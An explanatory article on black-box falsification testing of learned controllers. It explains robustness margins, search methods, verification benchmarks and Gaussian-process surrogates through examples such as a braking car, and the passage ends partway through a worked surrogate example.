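# Black-box testing of learned controllers: why their safety margin under new conditions is unknown, and how surrogate models estimate it

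## What is tested, under which conditions, and what counts as a failure

A learned controller (or policy) is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Engineers train it from recorded data or by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Typical uses are steering a self-driving car and keeping a drone in the air. A controller can be safe under the conditions it met in training and still fail under others, such as a wetter road, a heavier load, or a car in front that brakes harder than usual. In black-box testing, the tester looks for these failures by running the controller in a simulator under chosen conditions and observing the outcome, without using any information about how the controller works inside.

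Much of the research concerns surrogates, because simulations take time and the possible conditions are endless. A surrogate is a fast model, fitted to past tests, that predicts the results of tests not yet run. The best-known kind is the Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for any set of test conditions. Bayesian optimization chooses each new test by a score computed from the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty. These methods assume that each test produces a number, not only a verdict of safe or unsafe.

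### One test from start to end

*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) tests a controller trained with a common reinforcement-learning method on the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The paper searches for conditions under which the controller fails. Seven numbers define each test: shifts in the cart's position and velocity, shifts in the pole's angle and angular velocity, the pole's mass and length, and the force of a push. Such a list is called the environment conditions, written e.

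The simulator sets up the cart and pole according to e and gives the controller an observation. The controller returns a push to the left or right. The simulator then computes where the cart and pole are a moment later and gives the controller a new observation. This repeats for at most 400 steps. The controller and environment form a closed loop, meaning that each affects the other at every step. Errors therefore carry forward, since a bad push at step 10 changes what the controller observes at step 11.

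Each run produces a trajectory, the record of states over time. A program called a monitor compares the trajectory with the specification, the safety requirement written in a form that a program can check. In the cart-pole study, the cart had to stay within one unit of the centre, its momentum had to stay below 1, and the pole had to stay within 9 degrees of vertical. The monitor returns a single number, the safety margin ρ(e), which the literature calls the robustness value. It is positive when the trajectory satisfies the specification and negative when it violates it, and it is larger when the trajectory stays further from a violation. Conditions e under which ρ(e) is negative are called a counterexample, and searching for one is called falsification.

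The margin is a function of e alone because e determines the whole trajectory in this simulator. If a simulator has its own randomness, two runs at the same e can give different margins, so the usual approach is to treat each measured margin as the true margin plus random noise.

Some conditions change during the test, and the tester has to describe them with a finite list of numbers. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simulated car with automatic transmission, where the inputs are the throttle and the brake over 50 seconds. Seven throttle values and three brake values, evenly spaced in time and joined by interpolation, turn the two signals into ten numbers. As a result, the tester cannot test a quick tap on the brake between two of those points.

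A counterexample shows that the controller and its surroundings together violated the specification, but the controller may not be at fault. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a safety property generally covers both the system under test and its surroundings. In the cart-pole study, for example, the position shifts run from −2 to 2, while the specification allows the cart only −1 to 1. If the shift applies to the starting position, as it appears to, half of that range violates the specification before the controller acts. To learn about the controller, a tester has to choose ranges in which a competent controller could succeed.

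Test results also depend on the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the real system. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) distinguishes three ways a simulator can lose fidelity: simplified equations of motion, less accurate sensors, and missing weather or disturbances. A counterexample found in a low-fidelity simulator may not occur in a more accurate one.

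### How a requirement becomes a number

Testers usually write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Each statement in it has a margin, and the margin of a long statement follows from the margins of its parts:

| Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
| x stays below the limit c | c − x |
| x stays above the limit c | x − c |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
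| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A, during a time window | the smallest margin of A in the window |
| at some time A, during a time window | the largest margin of A in the window |

The first two rows are signed distances to a limit. "And" takes the minimum because a pair of requirements is only as safe as the one closer to being violated. "Always" takes the minimum over time because a requirement that must hold throughout is only as safe as its worst moment.

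For the simulated car, one specification limits the speed to 120 during the first 20 seconds, so the margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak compare two inputs. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a peak of 119.6 in the window and a margin of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 and a margin of −0.21, so this input is a counterexample. With the first input, the car also exceeds 120, but shortly after the 20 seconds end, so it passes. The monitor checks only the written specification, which may omit some of what its writer wanted.

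Conditional rules can be written with "or". *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a quadcopter that must not fly higher than 3 m when its battery is below 30%. This means that either the battery is above 30% or the altitude is below 3 m, so the margin at any moment is the larger of b − 0.3 and 3 − h, where b is the battery level and h is the altitude. With the battery at 25% and the quadcopter at 2 m, the two values are −0.05 and 1, so the margin is 1. At 3.5 m they are −0.05 and −0.5, so the margin is −0.05. The margin is still −0.05 at 30 m, because the battery value remains the larger of the two.

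That last value shows a defect in the margin. The quadcopter is ten times too high, but the margin has not changed, because one quantity is a fraction and the other is in metres. When signals have different units, one can mask another. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition of falsification tools, calls this the scale problem. Testers can rescale the quantities to a common range, but as Corso and colleagues note, they may not know the range beforehand. Comparing margins across specifications makes little sense for a related reason. In one competition benchmark, a neural network controls a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5, so the margin can never exceed 0.25. In another, an F-16 must stay above the ground, and the margin is the lowest altitude it reaches.

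### The braking car

The running example is a simpler case, in which a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle a fixed distance ahead. The road has a friction coefficient μ, which is high on dry asphalt and low on ice. Many times a second, a learned controller receives the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, and sets the brake. Friction is the only environment condition here, so e = μ, but a tester could also include the starting speed or the delay of a sensor.

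The specification is that the car always stays short of the obstacle. By the rule for "always", the margin ρ(e) is the smallest gap during the test. Since the car only moves forward, this is the gap when it stops, in metres. If the car stops past the obstacle's position, ρ(e) is minus the distance it overshot. To measure that distance, the simulator has to let the car drive through the obstacle, because a simulation that ended at contact would give zero for every crash.

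Suppose a tester tries two roads, the second more slippery than the first, and the car stops with 15 m to spare on the first and 3 m on the second. A record of passes and failures would show two passes and give no hint about where to test next. The margins show that the car comes closer to failing as friction falls, so a slightly more slippery road is a sensible next test. The main benefit of a signed margin is that it makes passes comparable, so a search can move toward failures before it has found one. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) found that a search guided toward smaller margins falsified specifications of complex models more consistently than uniform random sampling did.

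Ghosh and colleagues also use the margin to rank failures, treating a lower value as more dangerous. This is reasonable for the car, since a car that needs another 20 m usually hits the obstacle faster than one that needs another 2 m. It is plainly not reasonable for the quadcopter at 30 m. The margin is also not a smooth function to search, because the minimum and maximum can produce a kink where a different part of the specification starts to determine its value.

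### Three different questions about the same controller

Corso and colleagues divide the field into three tasks. In their formulation, an adversary disturbs the environment at every time step, but the formulation also applies directly to a list of conditions e.

Falsification is the search for any e with ρ(e) < 0. It doesn't require knowing how common the conditions are, and it suits engineers who want to find and fix unknown ways of failing. Most-likely-failure analysis adds a probability distribution p(e), taken from data or expert judgement, and looks for the e with the highest p(e) among those where ρ(e) < 0. Failure-probability estimation estimates the probability that ρ(e) < 0 when e is drawn from that distribution. This is the figure that matters for acceptance and certification.

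In the braking example, each task has a different answer. A search for the lowest margin is likely to end on the iciest road in the permitted range, where perhaps no controller could have stopped the car. The most likely failure may well be an overshoot of half a metre on an ordinary wet road. The failure probability of the same controller will differ between a mild coast and a mountain pass because p(e) changes, although ρ(e) is the same function in both places. A method that is good at one task can therefore be poor at another. If a tool directs its tests towards failures, a far higher share of them will fail than would on the road, so the tester can't estimate the failure probability by counting failures without correcting for how the tests were chosen.

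### Why a black box, and how to search it without a surrogate

A black box is a system that testers run without using knowledge of its inner workings. Sometimes those workings are secret. A neural network's weights are usually available, but nobody can work out from them how the closed loop will behave. Corso and colleagues note that formal methods can prove properties of small networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Black-box tests also do not depend on how engineers built the controller, so the same procedure can compare two quite different controllers.

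Formal verification, where it works, can prove that no counterexample exists, but a finite number of test runs cannot do so without further assumptions about how ρ(e) behaves between the tested points. Ghosh and colleagues identify the main difficulty as not knowing beforehand how ρ depends on e.

The simplest search method is random sampling, which draws each e independently of earlier results. Simulated annealing proposes a condition e′ near the current e. It always moves to e′ if the margin is lower, and otherwise moves with probability exp(−β(ρ(e′) − ρ(e))), where a larger β makes moves to higher margins less likely. Evolutionary search keeps a population of conditions, combines those with low margins and randomly alters some. CMA-ES, a widely used relative, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the better ones.

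Simulated annealing and CMA-ES use the margins from earlier simulations to choose which conditions to try next, so Ghosh and colleagues go too far when they write that these methods make no use of such information. Both methods lack a model that predicts the margin at untested conditions, which is the difference that matters when comparing them with surrogates.

Random sampling can find failures in fewer simulations than a dedicated search tool. In the 2026 competition, each tool had ten attempts at every specification, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. One rule for the automatic-transmission car limits the engine speed during the first 10 seconds. With piecewise continuous inputs, random sampling violated this rule in all ten attempts, after 7.6 simulations on average, which suggests that roughly one random input in eight is a counterexample. ATheNA, a tool that applies simulated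 annealing to a blend of the margin and a hand-written score, also succeeded every time but needed 179 simulations on average. Another rule limits the car's speed to 120. Random sampling and ATheNA both failed to violate it in all ten attempts, while ForeSee, which combines CMA-ES with a tree search over the parts of the specification, succeeded in eight, after 473 simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues also mention models that take hours for a single simulation. At one hour each, 473 simulations would take almost three weeks. A surrogate's extra computation to choose each test is most likely to be worthwhile when failures are rare and simulations are slow.

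## Why no formula gives the safety margin in advance

For a simple enough controller, the safety margin does have a formula. Suppose the braking car follows a fixed rule instead of a learned controller, and brakes fully as soon as the obstacle is 35 m away. At speed v, a car needs v²/(2·9.81·μ) metres to stop on a road with friction μ, where 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. The margin is whatever remains of the 35 m:

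ρ = 35 − v²/(2·9.81·μ)

At 20 m/s, the formula gives a margin of +5.9 m for μ = 0.7 and −5.8 m for μ = 0.5. The margin reaches zero at about μ = 0.58, so we know without running a simulation that the car fails on every road more slippery than that and passes on the rest. The formula also gives the slope of the margin, which is about 42 m per unit of friction at μ = 0.7 and about 82 m at μ = 0.5. A small loss of grip therefore reduces the margin roughly twice as much on the more slippery road.

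An engineer can also use the formula to choose the rule. A car that has to stop on any road with μ of at least 0.6 needs 34 m, so a 35 m rule leaves a metre to spare. Here the engineer chooses the margin and derives the controller from it, whereas the margin of a learned controller has to be found after the controller exists.

### What a trained network changes

Replace the rule with a trained network that sets the brake every tenth of a second for ten seconds, which makes 100 steps. At step k the network, written π, receives the speed vₖ and the gap dₖ and returns a braking strength bₖ between 0 and 1. The car then moves on:

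bₖ = π(vₖ, dₖ)

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − 0.1·9.81·μ·bₖ, but never below zero

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − 0.1·vₖ

If the car has stopped by the end, the margin is the final gap, d₁₀₀. The fixed rule had a short formula because the braking force was constant from a known point onwards, so one equation of motion covered the whole stop. With the network, the speed after one step depends on μ, so the next braking strength does too, and the speed after two steps depends on μ both directly and through the brake. A formula for d₁₀₀ would nest the network inside itself about a hundred times.

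A formula does exist. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and return it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The limits on the brake and speed only add a few more switches of the same kind.

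Some conditions, such as the starting speed or a constant error in the distance sensor, are added to terms in the equations. If the motion is also affine, the margin is a piecewise affine function of these conditions, made of flat pieces that join at their edges. Friction, μ, multiplies the braking strength. The speed after two steps contains μ times a braking strength that already depends on μ, and each further step can raise the highest power of μ by one. The margin is therefore a piecewise polynomial in μ, with powers up to 99.

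The problem is the number of pieces. With 64 units and 100 steps there are 6,400 switches, and so at most 2^6400 on-off patterns, a number with 1,927 digits. The real count is far lower because most patterns cannot occur. If all 64 units sit in one layer, for example, each switches along a straight line in the plane of speed and gap, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 regions. Even so, 100 steps allow 2,081^100 sequences of regions, a number with 332 digits. Most of these are impossible too, but finding out which ones occur means working through the conditions, which is the work the formula was meant to avoid.

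A tester who has the weights can find one piece of the formula with little computation, by running one simulation, noting which units are on at each step and multiplying out the polynomial. That piece is exact until some unit switches, which may happen at a friction value very close to the simulated one. There is no usable formula for the whole range of conditions that would show where the margin turns negative.

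### Access to the controller and to its surroundings

Ghosh et al. and Shahrooei et al. don't know how ρ depends on e because they treat the system as a black box, which is a choice of method rather than a discovery about learned controllers. This choice covers two different situations. A carmaker that buys driving software without its weights cannot calculate the dependence at all, while a team that trained the network itself has all the information it needs and is hindered only by the complexity. Corso et al. add that testers may also treat a fully known system as a black box when knowledge of its design doesn't help them.

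The controller's weights alone would not be enough to calculate the safety margin, because the margin depends on the whole closed loop. A formula would also have to model the tyres, the road, the sensors and the behaviour of other drivers.

Whether a controller meets a safety requirement can depend on details outside the network, such as what happens to its command between updates. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from a sister category of the falsification competition described earlier, compares four verification tools on control loops whose networks and equations of motion are public. In one benchmark, a network steers an inverted pendulum whose angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from half a second to one second after the start. The network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three of the tools proved that the pendulum always meets this requirement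 when the command stays constant between updates. The fourth, immrax, treats the network as if it acted continuously, and under this assumption it found a starting position from which the pendulum reaches the required range too late.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses the same benchmark with simplified physics that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, and the requirement fails there as well. The weights were identical in every analysis, so the change from a proof of safety to a counterexample came only from the timing of the loop and the way the motion was computed.

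### Intractable and undecidable calculations

Suppose now that the tester has the weights and all the equations. The simplest question about a network is whether, in a single pass, any input from a given set can produce an output in another given set. Katz and colleagues proved this question NP-complete for ReLU networks when linear constraints describe both sets, as Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) recount in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. NP-complete means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case. In the worst case, known methods have to try the on-off patterns of the network's units one by one, which can take time that grows exponentially with the number of units. The braking car uses its network 100 times in a row, and each pass starts from the result of the previous one.

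This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier. A stronger kind of result rules out any general method for hybrid systems, in which quantities change smoothly until a discrete event changes the law they follow. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998, the journal version of a 1995 paper) gives the example of a water tank with a valve. In one valve position the level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second, and in the other it rises by 1 to 3 cm per second. The reachability problem is to determine whether such a system can ever reach a given set of states, such as an overflowing tank, from its starting states.

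Henzinger and colleagues found a class of hybrid systems for which an algorithm can always answer this question. In these systems, every quantity changes at a rate between fixed limits. The system never compares two quantities whose rates have different limits, and whenever the limits on a quantity's rate change, the system gives that quantity a new value that doesn't depend on the old one. Removing either restriction makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for all systems. The problem is undecidable even for systems with only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, which can pause and resume. A car violates the restriction on new values because its speed carries on from the old value whenever the brakes engage or the gear changes.

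Even when the physics is simple, no algorithm can decide for every neural-network controller whether the system it controls will ever reach a given state. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this with a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose programs can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, and jump to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops. The proof builds a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs, which stand for the current line and the two counters, so that one pass through the network carries out one instruction. The controlled system only feeds the output back as the next input. This loop reaches the program's last line exactly when the program stops. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough for the proof.

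Neither result explains why the braking car has no usable formula, because both concern runs of unlimited length and the braking test ends after 100 steps. For one value of μ, the tester can simulate those steps and read off the margin. A whole range of starting speeds is also decidable in principle. Schilling and Zimmermann point out that a ReLU network turns a region with flat sides into finitely many such regions, and affine motion does the same, so after 100 steps the tester has finitely many regions to check. The construction with counters also needs numbers that can grow without limit, while speeds and distances in a car test stay within a modest range. Even if no algorithm works for all systems, many individual systems can still have a proof. The obstacle for a test of fixed length is the amount of computation, while undecidability matters for open-ended questions, such as whether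 a controller that runs indefinitely will ever reach a bad state.

### What training determines

Engineers usually train a controller to be safe, but they cannot infer its safety margin from the training, because reinforcement learning raises the average reward over the conditions that occur in training. Ghosh and colleagues note that even methods designed for uncertain environments measure performance in expectation, that is, as an average. Many different functions ρ(e) are compatible with the same average.

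Suppose that training consists of a hundred equally common situations, including one with a very wet road and one with a car that starts unusually fast. One controller crashes only on the wet road and another only after the fast start. If both crashes carry the same penalty and everything else is equal, the two controllers have the same average reward, although their counterexamples are in different situations. A third controller might stop safely in all hundred situations and still earn the same reward, if it brakes so early that its total penalty for lost time equals the penalty for one crash. The average reward contains no information about how any of the three would behave under conditions that never occurred in training, such as sheet ice.

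Training by imitation has the same weakness. Several controllers in the verification competition learned to copy a conventional controller. This training reduces the network's average deviation from the controller it copies, but the deviation can still be large in a small range of conditions.

Two controllers from the competition can be compared almost directly. Both steer a small robot past an obstacle to a goal within six seconds, and both have two hidden layers of 64 units. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with adversarial training, which adjusts the weights for whole sets of nearby states at a time. Both meet the requirement from every starting position in a small square, but this is much harder to prove for the standard controller. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the adversarially trained one, and JuliaReach could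 prove the requirement only for the adversarially trained one. This is probably because the standard controller reacts more strongly to small changes in its inputs, which testers could not tell from seeing every run pass.

A robustness label from training doesn't determine the sign of ρ(e) for a particular requirement either. A double-pendulum benchmark provides a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, each with its own specification. The more robust controller violates its specification, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the less robust one satisfies its own. This doesn't show that the more robust controller is worse, because it has to keep within tighter limits.

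### Where the margin jumps

In the braking example with a ReLU network, the margin is continuous because every step of the calculation is, so a tiny change in friction causes a tiny change in the final gap. The minimum and maximum in a specification can add kinks, where the margin's slope changes abruptly. Discrete decisions and physical contacts are worse because they can make the margin itself jump.

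The margin can jump even with the fixed rule. Suppose a computer applies the 35 m rule ten times a second. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m between checks. If it starts 101.00 m from the obstacle, one check falls at exactly 35 m, and the car brakes there. If it starts at 101.01 m, the gap at that check is 35.01 m, so the car doesn't brake until the next check, at 33.01 m. On a road with μ = 0.7, the extra centimetre lowers the margin from 5.9 m to 3.9 m.

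Learned controllers make such decisions whenever they pick one option from a list. In the competition's aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, a set of neural networks advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Every second, the networks score nine possible advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb", and the pilot receives the one with the highest score. When two scores are almost equal, a tiny change in altitude can change the advisory.

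In the tested encounters, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The tools examined four initial rates of descent. If the pilot always responds with the middle permitted acceleration, the encounter is safe at 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and unsafe at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always responds in the least favourable way, only 19.5 is safe.

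The benchmark's equations suggest that the change from safe to unsafe is gradual. If the networks advise the pilot to climb, or not to descend, from the first second on, the smallest separation for the middle acceleration is about 108.8 feet at the lowest rate of descent, 102.8 at the next and 94.8 at the third. The margin falls by 6 feet and then by 8, crossing zero between the second rate and the third. It would drop abruptly if a slightly different starting altitude delayed this advice by one second. At 22.5 feet per second, such a delay would reduce the smallest separation from 102.8 to 80.3 feet.

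CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible across the whole range of altitudes under study, so the ranges it proved safe contain no jump of this kind. The networks switch advisories somewhere outside those ranges, and a tester who observes only a few runs cannot tell where.

Contacts have a similar effect. A walking robot whose foot clears a step by a millimetre keeps walking, but one whose foot catches the edge may fall. If the margin is the lowest height the robot's body reaches, it can drop from a safe value to almost zero between two nearly identical step heights. In both cases, tests on one side of the jump don't show what happens on the other, so a search that follows falling margins may miss the failure.

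### The objection that tools can prove bounds without a formula

Formal verification can prove that a requirement holds over a whole range of conditions without listing all the pieces of ρ(e). A verification tool starts from the range and computes, step by step, a region that is certain to contain every state the system could be in. If this region never touches a forbidden state, the requirement holds for the entire range, including conditions that nobody simulated. For a single range, this is a stronger guarantee than any number of tests can give.

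The method overestimates the set of states the system can reach, because the tool has to enclose the true set in a simple shape such as a box. Each box is a little too large, and the next step starts from that box and adds its own excess, so the overestimate grows. If the final region overlaps with a forbidden state, the system may be unsafe or the region may just be too big. The tool then reports an inconclusive result, or splits the starting range into smaller parts and tries again.

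The results in the 2026 competition vary widely from one benchmark to the next:

| Benchmark | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 50 | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 30 | CROWN-Reach proved it in about 2 minutes and CORA in about 7; JuliaReach could not |
| Quadrotor | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; inconclusive for JuliaReach |
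| Cart-pole | 500 | CORA proved it in about 4 minutes, but only for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | no tool proved it |

The car-following case is similar to the braking example. A car in front suddenly slows down, and a network with five layers of 20 units has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. A proof that takes a few seconds is clearly better here than a programme of simulations, but it covers only the conditions in the benchmark, where the starting speeds vary by just 0.2 and the physical constants are fixed. An engineer can include friction as another varying quantity, but this makes the starting range larger and the enclosure looser.

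The harder benchmarks show how quickly this happens. For the quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting range into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a range one hundredth as wide in each of the six quantities that vary, which is a trillionth of the original volume. The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and simple dynamics, and its simulations look stable, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance and CORA's enclosure grows out of control. For the cart-pole, Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the large number of control steps, each of which adds some excess.

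They also describe the networks in the competition as fairly simple. None has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, and no controller takes more than twelve inputs, so none processes camera images. The twelve benchmarks were the same in 2025, and the returning tools could settle essentially the same problems. The tools mainly got faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

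Newer methods extend this limit. CLIPPER, introduced by Akinwande and colleagues in September 2026, treats all the time steps as one large calculation, so it tracks how a state at one step relates to states at later steps. When its bounds are too loose, it splits the problem, either by dividing the range of a state at some step or by treating the on and off cases of a unit separately. It only has to split units that could be either on or off in the range under study, so it avoids going through all 2^6400 patterns.

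On a set of twelve problems whose physics advances in discrete time steps, CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold. It took 79 seconds on the robot with unicycle-like steering. Two older tools of a related design took about 1 hour and 4.5 hours, while CORA took 13 seconds. Every tool in this comparison failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle" and write that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

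The objection is therefore right for small networks with known equations. Anyone who tests such a controller without first trying a verification tool is probably wasting simulations. No comparable proof is available so far for a large driving network in a detailed simulator. The verification tools CORA and CROWN-Reach themselves first run ordinary simulations from chosen or random starting points, and attempt a proof only if these find no violation.

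### The objection that engineers already know a lot

Even without a formula, testers know something about how conditions affect the controller, such as that a car takes longer to stop on a slippery road. If the margin always falls as friction falls, a controller that passes a test at μ = 0.6 will also pass on every road with more grip. Testers can then locate the boundary of failure by repeatedly halving the range of friction values, and ten tests narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. Testing would then need few runs, and surrogates would hardly be necessary.

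This reasoning is correct for the fixed rule but incomplete for a learned controller. The physical law is that more friction always shortens the stop for a given sequence of brake commands. But a learned controller reacts to speed and distance, which depend on friction, so its commands also change with the road.

That can go wrong. Suppose a network has learned to brake fully at 35 m, as the rule does, but to release the brake if the speed drops below 5 m/s while the obstacle is still more than 10 m away, which is sensible for a car that would otherwise stop much too early. Suppose also that such moments were rare in training, and that the network never learned to brake again afterwards.

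At μ = 0.7 the car slows to 5 m/s when it is 7.7 m from the obstacle, so it keeps braking and stops with 5.9 m to spare. At μ = 0.9 it slows to 5 m/s when it is 13.8 m away, so the network releases the brake and the car rolls into the obstacle. This controller passes between μ = 0.58 and about μ = 0.76 and fails on roads that are more slippery or drier. A tester who trusted the rule about friction would have declared the drier roads safe after a single test at μ = 0.7.

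Prior knowledge helps much more when the aim is to find a failure. The obvious guess that a system fails at the extremes of its conditions often worked in the competition. JuliaReach started the airplane and the "more robust" double pendulum from the highest permitted value of every quantity, and both violated their specifications. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that, on six specifications of the falsification competition, a language model typically produced a counterexample with its first simulation.

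These successes don't depend on whether the guess was well founded, because the simulation checks it. If the guess is wrong, the tester loses one run. When someone uses prior knowledge to skip tests, no simulation checks it, so a mistake stays hidden. Knowledge of the physics is therefore useful for deciding where to test first, but it can replace tests only if somebody shows that it also holds for the closed loop with this particular controller.

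### What a finite number of tests can cover

Finitely many tests would allow firm conclusions if we knew, for example, a limit on how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margins of two tests differ by at most L·r whenever no condition differs by more than r between them. L is called a Lipschitz constant. If a test at e gives a positive margin m, then the margin is at least m − L·r wherever every condition is within r of its value at e. This bound is positive when r is smaller than m/L, so one passed test shows that the margin is positive everywhere inside a cube of conditions centered on e, with half-width m/L.

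For the fixed braking rule, we can calculate L from the formula. On roads between μ = 0.6 and μ = 1, the margin changes fastest at 0.6, by 57 m per unit of friction, so L is 57. A test at μ = 0.7 gives a margin of 5.9 m, which means the car is also safe at any μ within 0.10 of that value, from 0.6 to 0.8. A test at μ = 0.9 gives 12.3 m, which means the car is safe within 0.22. Together, the two simulations prove that the car is safe on all of these roads.

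The number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of conditions. If every condition is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each test clears a cube with a half-width of 0.05, the cubes are 0.1 wide and ten fit along each condition. Covering d conditions then takes 10^d tests, which is a million for six conditions and a billion for nine. At one second per simulation, a million tests take about twelve days and a billion take almost 32 years. At one hour per simulation, a million tests take more than a century.

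These figures assume that every test has a comfortable margin. If the margin is only a fifth as large, the cube is a fifth as wide, and six conditions take about 16 billion tests. The cubes are smallest near the boundary of failure, where a tester most wants an answer. Some systems need fewer tests because their structure is simpler. If only two of nine conditions affect the margin, a hundred tests are enough, but the tester has to know beforehand which two.

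The tester also needs a value for L, which does not come with a learned controller. The tester can calculate an upper limit from the weights and the equations of motion by multiplying together the most that each step could enlarge a difference between two runs. If one step can enlarge it by 10%, then 100 steps can enlarge it by a factor of about 13,800. With that value, a margin of 6 m would clear less than half a millimetre of starting distance. The true L is probably much smaller, since a reasonable braking controller corrects differences instead of enlarging them, but the calculation, like the growing boxes in verification, does not account for this.

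Tests can only give a lower bound on L, the steepest change found between two tested points, because the margin may be steeper somewhere else. If the margin jumps, no finite L exists. In the example with ten checks per second, the margin changed by 2 m over a centimetre, and it would change by the same 2 m over a thousandth of a millimetre.

Without a limit of this kind, or some other assumption that connects one point with its neighbours, a passed test gives information only about the conditions it used. For example, the controller that releases its brake has rising margins of 1.0, 3.6, 5.9 and 7.8 m in tests at μ = 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, but at μ = 0.77 the car doesn't stop.

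## Gaussian processes: estimating the margin from past tests and choosing the next one

A tester can learn more from a few tests by assuming that similar conditions usually have similar margins. A Gaussian process uses this assumption to compute a predicted margin m(e) for each condition e, along with a standard deviation s(e) that measures the prediction's uncertainty and is small near past tests and larger away from them. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the margin can change, a Gaussian process only makes steep changes unlikely.

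### The prediction and its uncertainty

Before any test, the model treats the margins at all conditions as random numbers with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The tester has to supply a prior mean, which is the margin expected before testing, and a kernel k(e, e′), which is the covariance between the margins at e and e′. Ghosh and colleagues set the prior mean to zero because they have no knowledge of the system. A common kernel is the radial basis function, or RBF:

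k(e, e′) = a²·exp(−|e − e′|²/(2ℓ²))

Here a is the prior standard deviation, which measures how far margins typically lie from the prior mean. The length ℓ determines how quickly the correlation between two margins falls as their conditions move apart. The correlation is 0.61 at distance ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. Using the RBF kernel also assumes that the margin is very smooth, without kinks or jumps.

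Suppose that tests at e₁, …, eₙ gave the margins y₁, …, yₙ, and that each measurement contains random noise with variance σ². The prediction and its variance at a new point e are then

m(e) = kₑᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s²(e) = k(e, e) − kₑᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₑ

where y is the list of measured margins, kₑ lists the covariances between e and each tested point, K is the table of covariances among the tested points, and I is the identity matrix.

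Far from every test, kₑ is close to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean. If the prior mean is zero, the model gives the controller a 50% chance of failing there. The formula for s² doesn't contain y, so the uncertainty depends on the tests' locations, not their results. A result far outside the predicted range therefore doesn't increase the uncertainty elsewhere unless the tester uses it to re-estimate a and ℓ.

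The prior mean can also carry prior knowledge. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, by Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), gives the general formula, in which a known function ψ(e) replaces zero and the tests correct it:

m(e) = ψ(e) + kₑᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − ψ)

In the last bracket, ψ is the vector of the known function's values at the tested points. For a learned braking controller, the known function could be the margin of the fixed 35 m rule. The Gaussian process would then only need to model the difference between the network's margin and the rule's.

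### One step on the braking car

The fixed rule's margin at 20 m/s is 35 − 20.39/μ metres, so the reader can check every prediction against it. Suppose the tester doesn't know this formula and wants to test roads between μ = 0.4 and μ = 1.0. Two tests have given margins of 1.02 m at μ = 0.6 and 14.61 m at μ = 1.0. The model has a prior mean of zero, a = 10 m and ℓ = 0.2, and the simulator has no noise.

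With these settings, the prediction is a weighted sum of two correlations:

m(μ) = −0.97·c(μ, 0.6) + 14.74·c(μ, 1.0)

where c is the kernel divided by a². The weights come from (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, and they make the prediction agree with both tests. At μ = 0.6, for example, the correlation with the other test is 0.135, and −0.97 + 0.135·14.74 gives 1.02.

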